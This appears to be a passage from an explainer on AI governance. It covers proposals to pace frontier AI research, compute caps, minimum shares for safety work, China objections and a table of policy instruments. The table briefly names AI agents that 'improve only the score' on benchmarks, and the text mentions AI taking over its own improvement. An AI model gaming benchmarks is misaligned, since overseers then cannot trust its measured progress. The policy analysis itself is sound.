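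*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, far less than the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest.

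In the two-direction model, Amodei's proposal works mainly by reducing competition between companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A leader can benefit from a rule that preserves the current ranking, which is a reason for governments to set the limits on pace.

The think tank IFP proposes slowing down only if automated research crosses a danger threshold defined in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move chips and staff from the most dangerous research to serving customers, developing new applications or improving safety. IFP wants near-term policies that are useful even if the danger never appears, because advanced AI could also bring cures and economic growth. However, a threshold crossed during very fast progress leaves little time to respond.

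### What happened to earlier pledges

In 2023, OpenAI pledged compute to a new team for alignment research, but it dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Nobody outside the company could check how much the team had received, and OpenAI faced no penalty for falling short.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. With ε at 1, demand for safety relative to capability would have to rise almost eightfold to move the share from 6% to a third. The White House accord doesn't set a share for safety research.

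### Objections to shifting compute

Slowing American companies could let Chinese ones catch up. Parrack replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast if speed grows with the square root of compute. If the Chinese company put 66% of its compute into capability research and the American one put in 15%, the American company would do research about 90% as fast, so its lead would shrink slowly. With a cap of 19%, the two would do research at the same speed.

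This reply holds only if export controls continue to limit China's supply of chips and Chinese companies don't pool their chips. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models and worse algorithms to copy.

Companies could also relabel capability research as safety. Lifland and colleagues would require them to publish the code and results of everything they count toward the safety minimum, with few exceptions. A company would then gain little from counting a better training method as safety research, since its rivals could use the method too. But foreign rivals could also use it, and some safety results are dangerous to publish. Audits help, and they work better when the target is large. Even with an error of six percentage points, a company that reports 25% is still far above 6%.

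Some safety research also advances capability, even when everyone labels it honestly. Gan tested rules that a regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works. Ignorance of its productivity did little harm, but ignorance of whether it also advances capability raised the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Dean and Larsen count all work that advances both safety and capability as capability research, which avoids a loophole but sacrifices some useful projects.

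Finally, customers may lose services, as they do in the schedule that lowers Gan's probability to 51%. Dean and Larsen's plan, however, would give customers more than twice as much compute as before. They would wait longer for better models but get more use out of existing ones. This trade is good for them only if they can use the extra compute, which seems likely at Anthropic, where demand has usually exceeded capacity.

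### Which instrument fits which problem

Compute disclosures are a sensible first step because nearly every limit on research depends on knowing how companies allocate their chips. They also help show which of these problems a company has.

| Problem | Instrument | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't pay for the harm they cause | Liability | The damage exceeds what they own |
| The harm is too large to repay, but inspectors can test for it | Standards | Companies do the minimum |
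| A safety method would help everyone, but no customer will buy it | Purchase commitments | Officials can't define success |
| Researchers can't tell whether a method works | Benchmarks | Agents improve only the score |
| Results arrive too late for the newest model | Early access | Someone steals the model |
| Outside researchers have ideas but no chips | Subsidized compute | The money pays for work that would have happened anyway |
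| Companies would slow down if their rivals did | A cap on capability compute | Rivals abroad ignore it |
| A cap frees chips, but safety research doesn't get them | A minimum share for safety | Companies relabel other work |
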